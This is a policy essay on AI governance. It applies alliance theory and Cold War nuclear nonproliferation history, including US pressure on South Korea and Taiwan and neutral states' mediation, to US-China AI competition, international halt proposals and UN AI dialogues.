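Beliefs about how quickly an AI lead becomes decisive could affect alliances much as beliefs about attack did in 1914. A government that expects the first AGI to be decisive within months would have to back its developers and allies at once, with few conditions, while one that expects followers to catch up could leave more of the effort to its partners. This is only an analogy, and both world wars suggest that governments may be very confident in the wrong belief.

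Developers and governments have reasons to pass the buck on safety whatever they believe about speed, because research and rules that reduce a shared risk help everyone. For example, in August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models plan and test for catastrophic harms. It argued in a letter that the federal government should set such rules, which was a reasonable position, since fifty sets of state rules could be hard to follow. The letter does not prove that OpenAI hoped to escape regulation, but the governor vetoed the bill in September, which left the job to Congress, and Congress passed no equivalent that year or the next.

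Spending on shared research is also small. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic donors, announced a fund of just over $10 million for outside safety research. Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI that year was $10 billion. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2 percent of published AI research between 2017 and 2022. Buck-passing could explain these figures, but so could a lack of concern about safety. The companies also pay for their own safety research, which neither the size of the fund nor the share of publications fully captures.

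Testing is a partial exception. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, they did work that any other government could use for free. But Washington had a competitive reason to examine a Chinese model, and might be less eager to publicize the faults of an American one.

In the 1930s, Stalin hoped that his rivals would exhaust each other while the Soviet Union grew stronger. A developer that leaves safety research to others, by contrast, does not gain if they fail, because an uncontrolled AI system could harm it too. But it can gain for a while by spending the money it saves on making its own models more capable, and its managers, like the French chief of staff, may find reasons to believe that the risk is manageable.

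### Being pulled along by a partner

The clearest documented cases of one AI company speeding up because of another involve rivals rather than allies, so they are not strictly chain-ganging. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who had tested Bard had urged Google not to launch it. The race models describe Google's fear of losing customers to OpenAI better than Christensen and Snyder's theory does, since that theory concerns fears like Germany's of losing its ally Austria-Hungary.

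Anthropic described a similar pressure in its safety policy of October 2024. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It also promised to press the American government to regulate in that case. The policy shows how one reckless developer could lead a careful one to loosen its rules, though it is not evidence that Anthropic had used the exception.

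Microsoft and OpenAI come closer to the original meaning, because they were partners and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. OpenAI could not easily have punished Microsoft by leaving. But Microsoft's test did not lead OpenAI to rush its own release of GPT-4, which came in March 2023 after months of testing.

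Governments can face similar pressure from their own companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. The rules would have applied to two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. A government with one national developer cannot easily replace it, which gives the developer some of the influence that Austria-Hungary had over Germany.

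Governments that sped up their frontier AI work because they feared losing an ally are much harder to find, so chain-ganging between states in an AI race remains an analogy. A crisis over Taiwan may be the likeliest way for it to happen, since the United States depends on TSMC's factories for its best chips. American leaders who thought they could not do without those factories would find it hard to make their support for Taiwan conditional.

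### Whether two tight blocs would help

Waltz's remedy for both failures was a world of two powers, each too strong to need its allies. Christensen and Snyder broadly agree, but call bipolarity "an ameliorator rather than a panacea". They argue that a superpower should spend on an ally only what the ally is worth, and that Cold War leaders sometimes spent far more because of domestic politics or mistaken ideas.

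Bloc leaders can avoid chain-ganging if they do not depend on their allies, but tight blocs do not provide that independence. Europe in 1914 had two fairly tight blocs, whose members were so evenly matched that no continental power felt it could let a major partner fall. An American-led AI project would be safer from chain-ganging if the United States could continue after any one member left. Adding members whose chips or machines the United States could not replace would make the project more like the alliances of 1914.

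Smaller members would face the opposite problem, because a leader that does not need them can ignore them. If Washington decided to race, a French or South Korean partner in a joint project could do little to slow it and would share the consequences of an accident. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, expects America's Asian allies to have less room to hedge as the rivalry with China grows. Beckley's four cases show that allies can still restrain a superpower, but those allies had their own governments and armies, and a laboratory's junior partners would have less to bargain with.

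Tight blocs might reduce buck-passing between developers, since a single joint project could not leave its testing to another, but they could increase it among governments. If South Korea expected the joint project to do all the testing, it would have less reason to pay for its own testers, and there might be nobody outside the project to catch a mistake.

Loose blocs would not necessarily be calmer either. In *Alliance System 1914*, Kronenbitter (2019) argues that governments took the risks they did in 1914 because they doubted that their allies would keep their promises, not because the blocs were rigid. A bloc leader unsure of its partners may promise them too much. In AI, it could offer chips with fewer safety conditions to a country hedging between the blocs, for fear that the country would otherwise turn to China.

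Priebe and colleagues report that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts, which suggests that the terms of an AI alliance matter as well as its tightness. Members could agree to supply chips or chipmaking machines only while the leading project passed specified safety tests. The Netherlands would have leverage because it already licenses exports of ASML's advanced machines, as would South Korea, whose companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. France would have less because it has little that is essential to the project.

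## Bloc leaders who stopped their allies' nuclear programs

Bloc leaders have attached conditions to their help before, sometimes successfully. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for their defence, give up work towards nuclear weapons. These cases are the best historical evidence that blocs can reduce danger, because no power outside the bloc could have pressed either government as hard. Many of the American records are now public, largely because the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, requested and published them.

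### South Korea and the French plant

In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee already thought Washington had responded weakly to North Korean attacks. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes how doubts about American protection led Park to start a secret weapons program, Project 890.

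Nuclear reactors create plutonium in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant extracts it. South Korea first tried to buy the technology from American and Japanese companies, but opposition from Washington ended that attempt. According to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024), South Korea then turned to France and signed a contract for a plant in April 1975. American officials calculated that the plant could extract 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

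The program did not stay secret for long. In July 1974 the American embassy reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted the ability to build nuclear weapons. That autumn Kissinger, the secretary of state, learned Park had told Korean journalists he wanted bombs by 1977. In November a French diplomat confirmed the talks about the plant. By January 1975 American intelligence agencies had concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years. Park might have hidden his scientists' work for longer, but he had to buy the plant from France, and French diplomats talked to Washington.

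The United States first put pressure on South Korea's suppliers. Canada had sold India the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's nuclear test in May 1974. After the test, it broke off talks about selling South Korea a similar reactor and made ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition for selling power reactors. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975. A French official said his country would not object if Seoul cancelled the reprocessing plant it was buying from a French company, as long as the company recovered its costs.

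In the late summer of 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Seoul to cancel its planned French reprocessing plant. He could warn that Congress would otherwise refuse loans for South Korea's next American reactor, and he offered to support a plant shared by several Asian countries. The South Koreans refused in September and again in October. They said their plant was for research, and asked why Washington accepted a much larger French plant in Japan. Sneider replied that Japan did not border North Korea.

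In *Korean Reprocessing*, senior State Department officials Habib and Lord (1975) recommended in November that the United States press Seoul harder, because they saw "an element of bluff" in its position. They proposed threatening to withdraw a request to Congress for $249 million in reactor credits and warning that future nuclear cooperation was at risk, but they ruled out threats to the security relationship. Kissinger chose their approach on 2 December.

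Meanwhile the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was withholding approval of the plant. Choi and Lee think Seoul gave up once it saw that France would not deliver. Canada added pressure by setting a deadline of 26 January 1976 for signing a Canadian reactor deal, and South Korea cancelled the French contract that month. Washington had also been negotiating with Giscard about American help with missiles and computers for France's own nuclear force, so it stopped South Korea's weapons program partly by assisting France's.

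Kissinger was too optimistic when he agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow" against South Korea's nuclear program. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports the exchange. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) uses a 1978 CIA report to show that Park suspended the program, Project 890, only in December 1976, after American officials had told his ministers that it threatened the alliance. Missile work resumed in September 1977, after President Carter had ordered plans to withdraw American nuclear weapons and ground troops. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power after Park's assassination, scrapped what was left in 1981, when he badly wanted President Reagan's support.

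Reassurance mattered as well as threats. In July 1975, two of Kissinger's aides had warned that cancelling the plant would not remove South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb. After North Korean soldiers killed two American soldiers at the border in August 1976, the United States sent warships and flew B-52 bombers on practice runs. Hayes and Moon think this show of force helped persuade Park that he could do without his own bomb.

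It is unclear how much of a weapons program there was to stop. The CIA found that the group of about 50 people designing warheads suffered from "technical incompetence" and had made little progress. Some historians think Park meant to trade the program for security guarantees all along. But a working reprocessing plant would have left his successors much closer to a bomb, whatever Park intended.

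### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan also bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model as India's. In November 1972 CIA analysts judged that Taiwan intended to gain the ability to build and test a nuclear device, and that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Nixon had visited Beijing that February, and officials in Taipei wondered how long American protection would last. The Americans feared that a Taiwanese bomb would wreck their new relationship with China. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) traces the confrontations that followed.

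| Year | What the Americans learned | What they did | What Taiwan gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French companies | Sent a team to warn that nuclear cooperation was at risk | The plan for the plant, according to its foreign minister |
| 1976 | Taiwan was secretly seeking reprocessing technology | Protested formally | All reprocessing, in a written promise |
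| 1977 | Taiwan was still talking to a Dutch company, and the reactor's fuel pond had an exit that inspectors did not monitor | Demanded an end to weapons-related work and the transfer of all plutonium to the United States | The Dutch deal and a laboratory that could extract plutonium; it also shut down the reactor until 1978 |
| 1978 | A military institute might be enriching uranium | Sent a letter from the secretary of state | Any intention to build nuclear weapons, in a broader promise |
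| 1988 | Taiwan had built shielded rooms for extracting plutonium | Demanded that it dismantle them and close the reactor | The shielded rooms and the reactor |

Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's leader for most of this period, complained that Washington treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Burr attributes American influence to Taiwan's dependence, which gave Washington access it never had in India or Pakistan. He adds that an authoritarian government could comply without worrying about public opinion. A French or South Korean government that shut down a national AI laboratory on American orders today would have to answer to voters.

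The threats had less force once the United States switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. That January one senior official in Taipei argued that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer." Taiwan still relied on American weapons and reactor fuel, but it resumed work on extracting plutonium in the 1980s.

The decisive information in 1988 came from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, whom the CIA had recruited. He disappeared with his family while on holiday in January, and the CIA brought him to the United States. American officials then visited the institute and found the shielded rooms. Taiwan had not yet extracted any plutonium. Years of visits by American experts had not prevented the work from resuming, and without Chang the United States might have learned of it much later.

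### Which kind of pressure worked

Researchers disagree about why these programs ended. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that a protector stops an ally's nuclear program by threatening to abandon the ally, which cannot defend itself, and promising to stay if it complies. His main case is West Germany, which signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 after American leaders linked US protection to the country staying non-nuclear.

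In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that American laws passed in 1976 and 1977 deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programs. The laws threatened to cut aid over the spread of reprocessing and enrichment technology. The countries that went ahead anyway had less to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed. Counting only the cases in which Washington imposed sanctions therefore understates their effect.

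In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), Alexander Lanoszka finds that alliances do less to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons than most analysts assume, and that stopping a nuclear program is harder than preventing one. He thinks American coercion worked best where an ally relied on the United States for money and technology as well as defence. He also thinks troops stationed on an ally's territory do more than nuclear promises to make protection believable.

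The South Korean records support parts of each account. Washington began with reactor loans, as Lanoszka would expect, and South Korea cancelled the French plant before the Americans openly put the alliance at stake. But Park suspended the wider program only afterward, which fits Gerzhoy's argument. Taiwan fits Miller's account less well, because its government returned to forbidden work after the new laws, while it still depended heavily on American supplies. Perhaps it would have gone much further without those laws.

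Threatening to abandon an ally also strengthens the ally's reason for wanting a bomb. The threat works only if the ally believes the protector will leave if the ally disobeys and stay if it complies. Carter's plan to withdraw troops from South Korea regardless of what Seoul did weakened Seoul's belief that the United States would stay if it complied.

### The allies that went ahead

Britain helped the United States build the first atomic bombs, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and France followed in 1960. Both countries had experienced scientists, their own industries and governments that tied the bomb to national rank. The United States also needed them in Europe against the Soviet Union, so a threat to leave them undefended would have been hard to believe.

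Israel had no American defence treaty to lose. American experts visited its reactor at Dimona in the 1960s, but Israel restricted what they could see. Habib and Lord recalled that the United States eventually ended the visits so as not to remain associated with the reactor. In 1969 Nixon in effect accepted a nuclear-armed Israel that would neither test a weapon nor announce one. Hayes and Moon report that Park's staff saw that Israel still received American military aid and concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a South Korean bomb too.

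The Soviet Union failed with China for a different reason. In 1957 it agreed to help China build nuclear weapons and promised a sample bomb, but it withdrew the promise in 1959 and called its advisers home in 1960. China depended heavily on Soviet equipment, and Soviet specialists had worked inside its program, so Moscow had about as much knowledge and influence as any bloc leader could hope for. But once it had withdrawn its help, it had little left to threaten China with. China tested a bomb in 1964.

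These cases suggest that a bloc leader can stop an ally's program if the ally depends on it, the work needs facilities that outsiders can detect, and the ally believes the leader's threat and can avoid the loss by complying. The leader also needs other suppliers to cooperate. Habib and Lord warned that American leverage shrank whenever South Korea could buy nuclear technology elsewhere, and the plant would probably have gone ahead if Giscard had approved it.

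The bloc leader must also want to stop the program, and the United States sometimes put competition with the Soviet Union ahead of limiting nuclear weapons. It resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and it helped France with its nuclear force in the 1970s. Carter cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program in 1979, but after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Reagan restored the aid on a larger scale because he needed Pakistan's help.

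### The bargain between the superpowers

Washington would have found it harder to restrain its allies if Moscow had been arming its own. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers struck a bargain in which each would keep its allies from getting nuclear weapons as long as the other did the same. The Soviet Union was most concerned about West Germany. In the mid-1960s the United States gave up a plan for nuclear-armed ships with mixed NATO crews, which would have given West Germans a part in handling nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to nuclear weapons in Europe that stayed under American control. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

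The two blocs continued to cooperate less formally after the treaty. In 1974 and 1975, Soviet officials joined talks with the United States, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan about limiting exports of sensitive nuclear technology. The resulting rules made it easier for Giscard to refuse South Korea.

Two tight blocs made this bargain simpler, because it could cover many of the countries able to build a bomb. But China and France were already outside either leader's control, and neither joined the treaty until 1992. According to Choi and Lee, French critics saw the treaty as a façade that let the two superpowers keep control of nuclear weapons.

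The critics had a point, because the treaty set no limit on the two leaders, whose combined stockpiles grew from about 39,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in 1986. There was still much to gain from restraining allies alone, since an extra nuclear power adds to the danger even if the existing ones are careful. But the lack of limits on the leaders is a serious weakness if the model is applied to AI, because the risk of losing control of AI lies mostly with the two leaders' own developers.

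### Leverage over allied AI programs

The United States has strong leverage over its allies' AI programs. Most leading developers outside China train on Nvidia's chips, and many rent them from American cloud companies. A French or South Korean developer that lost access to both would struggle to train a competitive model. Huawei makes too few chips to replace that supply soon, though allies could fall back on Chinese open models.

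On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used these export controls on a domestic company, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a website about national security law, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A government that can make companies in its jurisdiction withdraw AI models can also make them behave more like a single competitor in the race models.

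However, the order came after Anthropic had built and released the models, whereas in the nuclear cases the Americans intervened before the ally had extracted any plutonium. Timing matters more for AI because someone can copy a finished model and run it elsewhere, even after the chips that trained it are taken away. An order to withdraw a model also does not stop its developer from using it privately to build the next one.

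Under the order, an allied government that had built its services on one of the two models would have lost access for nearly three weeks because of a decision it had no part in. Such sudden losses could encourage France or South Korea to pay for models that Washington cannot switch off, much as Nixon's withdrawal of troops encouraged Park to seek his own bomb.

A large data centre is harder to hide than a nuclear weapons program, but its purpose is harder to identify. Data centres have many ordinary uses, whereas South Korea's proposed plant had little commercial purpose. To tell a forbidden training run from a bank's customer service system, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing.

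The leader's motives may be the biggest obstacle to restraining allies' AI programs. In 1975 the United States feared that a South Korean bomb would unsettle Japan and China and might drag American troops into a war (chain-ganging). By contrast, an ally's AI program that runs on American chips earns revenue for American companies and keeps customers away from Chinese models. Washington objects to data centres in Malaysia mainly because Chinese companies use them, and it has much less reason to ask whether a friendly developer tests its models well enough. A leader in a race may therefore use its leverage to keep allies out of the rival's camp, but otherwise encourage them to go faster.

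### Policing by Washington and Beijing

The nearest AI equivalent to the superpowers' bargain is a draft the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a worldwide halt governed by an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The institute estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

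The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models comparable to those of early 2025. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed, would need about two years to reach the upper limit.

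The two governments would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. As a last resort, members of the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project. The nuclear record makes this part of the plan fairly believable, since South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear programs when suppliers acted together. Similarly, few countries could build a frontier model without chips from companies that one of the two leaders can influence.

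The record offers much less support for the part of the draft that binds the leaders. South Korea complied because the United States could take away loans, fuel and eventually protection. No country has comparable leverage over the United States or China. Each would have to rely on inspecting the other and threatening to resume its own program, which is the problem Gan's model describes. The draft would also require more of them than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required of the superpowers, which kept their weapons. The institute acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the political will for such a deal does not yet exist.

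Binding the leaders removes the strongest French complaint about the earlier treaty, but other governments could still object that two countries decided when the halt would end and who could join the council. Some might refuse to sign, as France did in 1968, and a refusal would matter most if the country made chips or the machines to produce them.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Satellites and chip records would barely reveal such research, so the institute includes interviews and whistleblowers among its verification methods. Chang's defection suggests that insiders can reveal what official inspections miss, but it came more than 14 years after Taiwan first promised to give up reprocessing. A government that suspected a secret breakthrough in AI might have only months to find out whether it had happened.

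## Neutral states as mediators

An ally of either the United States or China would struggle to convince the other that it could inspect both sides' data centres fairly. States outside both blocs have a better chance. They can host talks in a place neither rival controls, suggest compromises that neither wants to be first to offer, and run technical checks that both might believe. They can also withhold things both want, such as votes, signatures or sites for data centres. During the Cold War, neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland tried all of this, as did non-aligned ones such as India, which had refused to join either camp.

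### The eight nations and the test ban

In March 1962 the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee began meeting in Geneva. It had five members from NATO, though France never took its seat, five from the Soviet alliance and eight others: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). Some of the eight were less neutral than others, since Brazil and Mexico had a defence treaty with the United States.

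The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been trying to agree on a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. Underground tests were the main obstacle, because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Western powers wanted foreign inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union saw these visits as a cover for spying.

On 16 April the eight submitted a joint memorandum suggesting that countries send readings from their own seismic stations to an international commission of scientists. If the commission could not explain an event, the country concerned could invite it to visit the site. Moscow could read this as making visits voluntary, while Washington could argue that the country had to invite the commission. The sponsors said they were offering new ideas, not a complete treaty, according to United Nations records of the talks.

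The memorandum changed how the superpowers negotiated more than it changed what they wanted. In May 1962 American diplomats in Geneva described their tactics in a cable home, the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. The Soviet Union claimed to accept the memorandum, so the Americans had addressed the memorandum in every statement on the test ban, hedging their comments as "tentative explorations". They advised that any new American proposal should be "at least superficially" related to it. They did not intend to adopt the eight nations' plan, but they would not openly reject it, because both superpowers wanted the good opinion of uncommitted countries.

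The eight then gave up some of this influence by declining to say what their wording meant. The American diplomats noted with relief that the East–West quarrel over the wording had deterred the eight from clarifying it. According to United Nations records, one speaker predicted that the eight would accept any reading the nuclear powers agreed on, as long as it ended all tests. In the United Nations transcript of the committee's 52nd meeting, another delegate called the memorandum "most useful" but complained that the conference seemed no closer to a treaty.

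That August, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty with an international scientific commission, as the eight had suggested, but still insisted on inspections. In November the UN General Assembly called for an end to all tests or, failing that, an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three nuclear powers agreed to the limited ban in July 1963, after ten days of talks in Moscow with no neutral state present. They never settled the number of underground inspections, the problem the memorandum had tried to solve.

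The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably did more than the eight nations to bring about the 1963 treaty. But according to United Nations records, one delegate told the General Assembly that the memorandum had "certainly unfrozen the situation". The committee also had the unplanned benefit that its American and Soviet delegates, who were already meeting in Geneva, could quickly sign the agreement for a hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963.

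### Swedish seismology

Sweden made its most lasting contribution through science. In 1969 it opened a seismic observatory at Hagfors that could detect foreign nuclear tests. In 1976 it persuaded the committee's successor to create a group of seismologists from both blocs and neutral countries. Swedish scientists chaired the group for most of the next twenty years, and in 1984 more than 30 countries joined its first large data-sharing trial. The group's work shaped the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

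The treaty has not come into force, but the network has detected every nuclear test North Korea has announced, including a very small one in 2006. This is good evidence that a neutral state can help build checks that rivals accept, and that doing so can take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground until the early 1990s, and the great powers stopped after the Cold War ended, when they had less reason to test.

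Sweden could detect Soviet nuclear tests without Moscow's permission because the seismic waves reached its station at Hagfors. A training run sends no such signal abroad, so a neutral AI inspector would need permission to enter the data centre or read its records.

Neutral inspectors can fail when they depend on the permission of the sides they inspect, as happened after the Korean armistice of 1953. The armistice created a commission to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland as neutrals, and the communist side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. The inspectors could not work freely in the North, and the American-led command ended their inspections in the South in 1956. Washington and Beijing could similarly disagree over which states count as neutral on AI.

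### The disarmament article

A neutral country also started the process that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland sponsored a General Assembly resolution calling for such a treaty in 1961, but serious negotiations began only after the superpowers settled their dispute over NATO's nuclear arrangements in late 1966. That left the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee little time. At a meeting on 10 March 1967, Mexico's representative warned that once the superpowers agreed on a joint draft, it would be impossible to change. He wanted the eight to take a common position, but Egypt's representative refused, saying that the group was not a bloc, according to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Note on Meeting of the Non-Aligned Group at the Eighteen Nation Committee* (1967).

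Harries (2015) recounts in *Disarmament as Politics* that the superpowers' identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from August 1967, contained nothing like the later Article VI, in which all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, introduced the article's wording that September. He called it an "imperfect obligation" because it named no measures and no firm deadline, but that view was too pessimistic.

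India and Sweden proposed tying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to specific steps, such as a full test ban and an end to producing material for bombs. The nuclear powers replied that insisting on such steps would make a treaty impossible. Sweden gave way, but India refused to sign.

Harries thinks it might have been impossible to win enough signatures without Article VI. On 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the superpowers would discuss limits on their missiles. The non-aligned states therefore probably helped bring the superpowers into arms talks, though the superpowers had their own reasons, and their combined stockpile kept growing for almost two decades.

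Bloc members also won concessions on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and Italy objected to making it permanent, and its initial term was set at 25 years. So a state can influence a superpower without being neutral. France and South Korea could also press Washington on the terms of an AI agreement, perhaps harder than Singapore could, because Washington would need their consent more.

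### The neutrals at Helsinki

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe ended in August 1975, when 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet Union had wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and Western governments had wanted freer movement of people and information. Swissinfo, a Swiss public news service, lists Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Cyprus and Malta among the members of the neutral and non-aligned group.

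Finland had offered in 1969 to host the conference. In July 1974, with the talks stuck on human contacts, the neutral delegations proposed a package. The text would recognise each state's right to make its own laws, as Moscow wanted, but outside the section on contacts, where Western governments feared it would cancel every promise. A related passage would require states to respect their international obligations when using that right. The proposal got the talks moving again.

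Nuenlist's *Expanding East–West dialog beyond bloc division* reports a common view that the four neutrals, Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, were crucial in finding compromises between the alliances. Some of this praise comes from participants, including a Swiss delegate who wrote that his country had gone from outsider to central actor. Zivotic (2025) similarly credits Yugoslavia with easing the confrontation between the blocs.

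The superpowers handled some of the most sensitive questions themselves. In early 1975 Henry Kissinger and his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, worked out the sentence allowing peaceful changes to borders, which mattered greatly to West Germany. West European governments, rather than the neutrals, pressed hardest for human rights. The neutrals had more room to act on matters the superpowers cared about less. They pushed for advance notice of military exercises, and the Final Act called for three weeks' notice of those involving more than 25,000 troops.

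Some of these lesser matters became important later. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77 dissidents used the Final Act's human rights promises against their own government. Neither the neutrals nor the superpowers had foreseen how useful the text would be.

### Talks between the AI rivals

Neutral ground seems to have helped the United States and China most when relations were worst. In May 2025, when each was charging tariffs of more than 100 percent on the other's goods, their officials met in Geneva, agreed to cut the tariffs and set up a standing channel for talks. Later rounds took place in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur.

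*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue within that channel in September 2026, during its eighth round. That round took place in the United States, so the rivals no longer needed a third country to host them. Britain, Sweden and Spain are all NATO members now, which suggests that a country need not be neutral to host talks.

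The rivals then reached the main agreements directly. Their presidents had decided in Beijing in May 2026 to open an official AI dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He had also said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

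Singapore has done more than any other hedging state to bring experts together. In April 2025 it gathered more than 100 AI researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China. They wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The list does not commit any company to do the research, but it showed that specialists from both countries could agree on priorities.

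In September 2026 a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, named testing, incident reporting and communication as areas where countries could find common ground (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The United States and China agreed on their incident channel that same week, but there is no sign that Singapore brought this about. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, then proposed a UN convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause and wanted common rules and testing standards instead (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Two months later, in Shenzhen, President Trump said the United States opposed global AI rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

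Other hosts did less to bring the rivals together. The United Arab Emirates and France co-chaired a conference on AI governance in Geneva in July 2025. Participants came from around 170 countries, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), but the conference produced a summary, not an agreement. India held a large AI summit in February 2026, but no major Chinese delegation came, partly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year. The United States used the summit to promote American AI exports.

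### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that in August 2025 created a UN scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to every country. All governments accepted the founding resolution, but that September the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI while China supported the effort, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In February 2026 the United States also voted against appointing the panel's members, two of whom were American academics.

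The panel nonetheless finished its first report in three months, in time for the Dialogue's opening session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), but the United States took part only at working level. The report may be more useful than the session. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a summary of a discussion among officials and specialists, reports that several participants were pleased that the panel had moved the UN's agenda beyond access to AI and into safety and security.

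In consultations before the Dialogue, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group chose safety. Many uncommitted states are therefore bargaining for chips, skills and models. They have less interest in slowing the two leaders down, and might drop a demand about safety in return for a promise of technology.

Xinhua's Wang and Chen (2026) also describe an event that Tsinghua University and the Simon Institute, a Swiss research organisation, held at the Dialogue. But American and Chinese experts can meet without such help. Tsinghua has run talks with Brookings, a think tank in Washington, since 2019. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), these unofficial talks let experts explore new issues before their governments have fully formed positions.

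In 1962, American diplomats felt obliged to seem interested in an eight-nation proposal, whereas in 2025 an American official publicly dismissed the UN's role. One reason may be dependence, since a country that trains its models on American chips cannot easily embarrass Washington. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman calls smaller nations dangerously dependent already and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse.

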